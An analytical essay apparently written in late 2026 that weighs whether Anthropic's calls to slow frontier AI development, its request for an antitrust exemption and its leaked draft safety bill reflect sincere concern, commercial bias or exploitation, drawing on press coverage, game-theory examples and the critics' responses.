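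Anthropic trailed OpenAI in 2023 but, as Karpf points out, is now winning the race. A leader may well prefer a slower race, so commercial interest could help explain Anthropic's call to slow down. But it doesn't explain Amodei's view of 2023 very well, since the pause that campaigners proposed that year would have helped Anthropic catch up.

He also wrote that coordination would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Anthropic promised to let evaluators in whatever its competitors did, but it would slow down only if they slowed down too. The bias claim predicts this, since it holds that labs will accept burdens that leave their position intact. But a sincere lab could set the same condition, because a less careful rival might overtake it if it slowed down alone.

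Others in the industry shared Amodei's idea. The AI Daily Brief reported that an earlier letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had circulated among staff at the leading labs and gathered more than 1,100 signatures. The signatories, who included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, warned that the world lacked the tools to slow AI down deliberately.

Support for the essay came within hours. Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also supported the essay (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*). Two days earlier, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the labs their chips, had publicly opposed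 slowing down.

Agreeing with an essay is easy, and none of these executives promised to delay a model. Altman's only specific commitment that day was the access for evaluators.

### The antitrust exemption

Amodei also asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could legally discuss some safety matters. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Labs can fairly easily defend an agreement to share safety test results. An agreement to improve their products more slowly is much closer to what the law is meant to prevent, because it leaves customers with worse products than competition would have.

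An invented example shows why labs might need such an agreement, and why regulators distrust it. Two labs each sell $10 billion worth of AI a year and spend $6 billion on developing new models. A lab that slows down halves its development costs, but if its rival keeps racing, it loses $5 billion of sales to that rival. One lab's yearly profit would then be:

| | Rival keeps racing | Rival slows down |
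|---|---|---|
| Lab keeps racing | $4 billion | $9 billion |
| Lab slows down | $2 billion | $7 billion |

Each lab earns more by racing, whatever its rival does, so neither will slow down alone. But if both slow down, each makes $7 billion instead of $4 billion. A lab that cared only about safety and a lab that cared only about money would both want permission to make this deal, so a request for a waiver is very weak evidence of a lab's motive.

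Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the administration's later criticism and describes the exemption the companies sought as broad. A column in The Patriot Post, a conservative site, included the demand that labs stop pretending they need to suspend antitrust law to "form a cartel". On the left, Hanley and Rao were equally hostile.

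But a cartel works badly if a large competitor stays out. Hoffman (2026) notes in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected the idea. Hoffman also thinks technology executives are too competitive to hold such a pact together. In the example above, a third lab that kept racing would take sales from the other two. The pact would be a good commercial bet only if the government made Meta slow down too, or if Meta was too far behind to matter.

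Legal writers had also identified the antitrust problem before Amodei had a use for it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argued that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs from joint testing and sharing information, even when the benefit is clear. An article in Lawfare called a coordinated pause possibly the most valuable safety measure open to the industry and the one most likely to raise antitrust concerns. In July, Senators Banks and Schiff had proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*), but agreeing to slow down goes much further than sharing information. In November, the business lobby was still debating whether labs need any exemption at all (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026, *AI & Antitrust*).

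A US waiver would not protect the labs everywhere. Constantin points out that the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and that it informally protects standards agreed between competitors only when they cover sustainability.

Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The next day Chris Lehane, its policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four consumers sued those three companies and SpaceXAI, Musk's lab, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow down. The plaintiffs argue that people who pay for AI subscriptions lose out when the products improve more slowly (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

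Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk. The lawsuit could matter more to the capture charge than the slogans about cartels. If a judge lets it proceed, the plaintiffs can demand internal messages, which could show whether executives discussed slowing down in terms of safety or profit margins.

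### The draft bill against the FRONTIER Act

Congress already had a bill on catastrophic risk when Anthropic wrote its own. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, after a discussion draft in June. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims to Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan House draft from June that would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and barred states from regulating AI model development for three years.

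*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's draft, last edited on 29 September, covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations and has a revenue test of $500 million. The computing threshold is a tenth of California's, but the revenue test again spares startups, which suggests that Anthropic was not trying to keep newcomers out.

The weakness lies in what the government could do about a dangerous model. The process would run roughly as follows:

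1. Evaluators register with the Commerce Department and assess a lab and its models periodically. The lab may pay them, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results.
2. An evaluator who finds an imminent danger of a listed kind must tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
3. The department asks a federal court in Washington to block the model. It has to make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's.
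4. The judge decides without deferring to the department or the evaluator, and must consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.
5. The court can block the model for 45 days if there is a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. The danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

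These details come from three press accounts besides Rijo's. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) covers the evaluators and the thresholds, The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) the choice of court, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the judge's instructions. Hashim also compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act:

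| Subject | Anthropic's draft | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Can certify themselves | FRONTIER requires them to meet outside standards |
| Blocking a model | Needs a court order | Probably harder than under existing law, according to one critic |
| Updating the rules | The Commerce Department can never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model | States can tighten their own laws today |
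| State laws | Overrides the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but not laws on child safety | FRONTIER does much the same |
| State orders to suspend a model | Stops states and their courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk | FRONTIER has no such clause |
| Security, containment failures and automated AI research | Good provisions | Better than FRONTIER |

The clause on evaluators would probably do the most damage in practice. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the "least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. To see how strong the incentive is, suppose a model brings in $5 billion a year, so that a 45-day block would cost its developer

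$5 billion × 45 / 365 = $616 million.

Suppose a strict evaluator has a 10% chance of triggering a block and a lenient one has a 2% chance. Choosing the lenient one saves the lab an expected 8% of $616 million, or about $49 million, which is many times the likely cost of an evaluation. The ban on paying for results wouldn't remove this incentive, because the lab chooses its evaluator before there are results.

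Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the judge must weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it on sale. The objection is slightly unfair, because a judge would reach that question only after the department had alleged an imminent risk of mass casualties. But a judge who must consider a lab's lost sales, and need not defer to the people who tested its model, could easily hesitate too long in an emergency.

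The lack of a power to update standards is the part of the draft bill that is hardest to reconcile with Anthropic's public position. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The bill would have overridden state laws and left the Commerce Department unable to set standards, so only Congress, the slowest institution of all, could have strengthened the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, said that a bill which preempts many state safety laws should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time".

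Although parts of the draft favored Anthropic, which wrote it, other parts would restrict Anthropic as much as any other lab. These would require labs to guard their models better and address the dangers of models escaping containment and AI taking over AI research, both of which Amodei had written about in September.

### The revolt and the reply

Safety advocates were furious. Calvin said the bill made him "viscerally angry". Hashim also counts Alex Bores among the critics, though Anthropic's staff had helped to fund his campaign for Congress four months earlier. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described Anthropic, long known for promoting safety, as now on the defensive.

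Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered within days. Mowshowitz (2026) reprints much of Cimino's reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft turned the company's published framework into legal language at policymakers' request, and left out Amodei's ideas on pacing because they were too new. He conceded that the wording on preemption needed work, and promised to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down its models. He defended preemption itself partly on political grounds, saying some members of Congress won't vote for a safety law that doesn't limit regulation somewhere else.

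Cimino compared the court procedure for blocking models to the one for dangerous workplaces and said that such a large power needed safeguards against abuse. Mowshowitz, who has been just as hard on OpenAI, replied that workplace regulators can get a temporary order without notifying the employer. He would let the government take a model down first and argue about it in court afterwards. Cimino correctly noted that the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion came from California law, and agreed that it was probably time to reconsider them.

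Anthropic had an understandable reason to want a judge involved, as any company would in its position. In June the US government had forced Anthropic's two best models off the market worldwide. The shutdown lasted 18 days according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, or 20 according to Parekh. Officials blamed a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amodei had told them he saw no need to switch anything off.

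However, Mowshowitz's procedure would also have involved a court, but at a later stage. Anthropic preferred the version in which its model stays on sale during the court case. Hashim calls the draft the work of a company that is "now focused on protecting itself", and that seems right about this clause.

In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He again rejected a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", and wanted the US to work with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The outline goes well beyond the October draft, and the speed limit would hurt the leading labs most. But outlining a speed limit is much easier than drafting the legal text, and Anthropic will have shown that it wants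 one only when it proposes it to Congress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will go well if everyone does their job.

### Do warnings sell AI?

Critics also explain the alarm as advertising, since a product that might end the world sounds worth paying for. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writes that Anthropic already has a marketing department and "It is called 'existential risk.'" He points to the timing, because in the days before the essay, Jacob Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger put the risk of extinction above 10%, and Anthropic published a report on the misuse of Claude. Quartz had already described Amodei's January essay as partly a "positioning statement".

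Coxon's resignation is hard to explain as marketing, since he told the public that Anthropic was gambling with their lives. The rest of the timing fits a marketing plan, because Anthropic was about to sell shares and, as Karpf notes, was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

Anthropic's sales figures don't show whether its warnings help it commercially. Its revenue was already running at $65 billion a year in August and it had made a profit for two quarters in a row, so the September essay can't have caused that success. The company's value rose after the essay, and the founders' shares were worth about 40% more at the November listing price than in an October estimate. The essay plainly didn't frighten investors off, but they were also looking at profits and new models, and nobody can separate the essay's effect from the effect of those. A proper test would check whether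 Anthropic's sales grow faster than its rivals' after each warning.

Amodei's November essay offers better evidence for a milder version of the claim. He writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in that practice. He says something similar sometimes happens with customers. So Anthropic's chief executive openly believes that a reputation for caution attracts staff and buyers, and he wants rivals to compete for the same reputation. This commercial benefit comes from seeming trustworthy, which a company can do without predicting catastrophe.

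Frightening talk can also backfire, because governments hear it too. Officials who have read for years that these models are dangerous will find it easier to order one off the market. At August's rate of revenue, 18 days of Anthropic's total sales would be worth

$65 billion × 18 / 365 = $3.2 billion.

The actual loss was smaller, since the two models earned only part of that and some customers will have switched to older models. The three weeks were still very expensive, and customers abroad learned that the US government could cut them off without warning.

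The shutdown was part of a longer conflict between Anthropic and the Trump administration. David Sacks had accused the company of fear-mongering the previous autumn. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. In September the FTC opened a broad investigation into the safety practices of Anthropic and OpenAI, days after Trump had praised the industry's ability to police itself (Raw Story's *Trump admin quietly opens broad probe after handshake 'self-regulation' deal*, 2026).

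These setbacks are real, but some are better evidence than others that Anthropic is sincere about catastrophic risk. Anthropic lost business by choosing to refuse the Pentagon, which shows that it will sometimes put a principle above a sale. The shutdown is weaker evidence because Anthropic did not choose it, and so is the FTC's action, because the agency also targeted OpenAI. Amodei also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, which would be the best evidence if outsiders could check the amounts.

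### Limits on capability

OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November. Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a lab pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Brockman had funded a campaign against state safety laws for much of the previous year, so either he became more worried or he prefers limits set by labs to those set by legislators.

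Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model typically gave to the word that actually came next, then

perplexity = 1 / p.

A model that typically gives the right word a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10, and a better one that gives it 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. A limit would forbid labs from going below a set perplexity until they had proved that their safeguards worked.

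Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. In 2020 he had helped to show how steadily text prediction, which perplexity measures, improves with more computing power. He also warned that the limit would push labs towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Such training can make a model much better at hacking but no better at predicting text, so a lab could obey the limit and still build something dangerous.

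Kaplan's objections are good, and they don't obviously favour Anthropic. Outsiders could judge this more easily if every lab published its figures, because they could then see whether each lab recommends the measure that would bind its rivals first. The proposal also faces the antitrust problem, since an agreement between competitors to cap the quality of their products is just what the four consumers are suing over.

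### Sincere, biased or exploiting?

Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest can't be aligned, however genuine the concerns are. He gives the example that Amodei did not delay the listing. The complaint is fair, because a company that wants time to think has little need for a record sum to spend on computing or for new shareholders who expect growth.

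Going ahead with the listing is weak evidence of insincerity, though. Hardly any chief executive would postpone a listing that his investors and thousands of employees were waiting for. If a sincere chief executive would postpone 5% of the time and one exploiting safety concern would postpone 1% of the time (both numbers are guesses), the likelihood ratio for going ahead is 0.95 / 0.99, or 0.96. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that Amodei was sincere would now lower it to 49%.

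The draft bill is much better evidence, because Anthropic chose every clause and did not expect the public to read it. If the company were exploiting concern about AI safety, we would expect its private requests to be weaker than its public ones, and on preemption they were. Cimino himself said the wording needed to match the published framework better. This gap is the most damaging thing in Anthropic's record on legislation. It could be the result of careless drafting, as he implied, but it favored the company.

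Still, the bias claim fits the whole draft better. A lab that only wanted to look responsible had no need to add rules on containment and automated research that went further than the bill already before Congress. Anthropic seems to have written down the dangers it believes in and then, clause by clause, made the law hard to use against itself. Its staff may have done the latter without noticing.

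Safety groups' criticism of the bill is strong evidence against the idea that their movement exists to serve Anthropic. Calvin's group had earlier gone to court against OpenAI, which made it easy to suspect that such groups attack only Anthropic's competitors. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, four days after the leak, the company promised to rewrite the bill. Anthropic's employees had also pledged shares that a month later would be worth about $20 billion, so critics hoping for some of that money risked losing it by speaking out.
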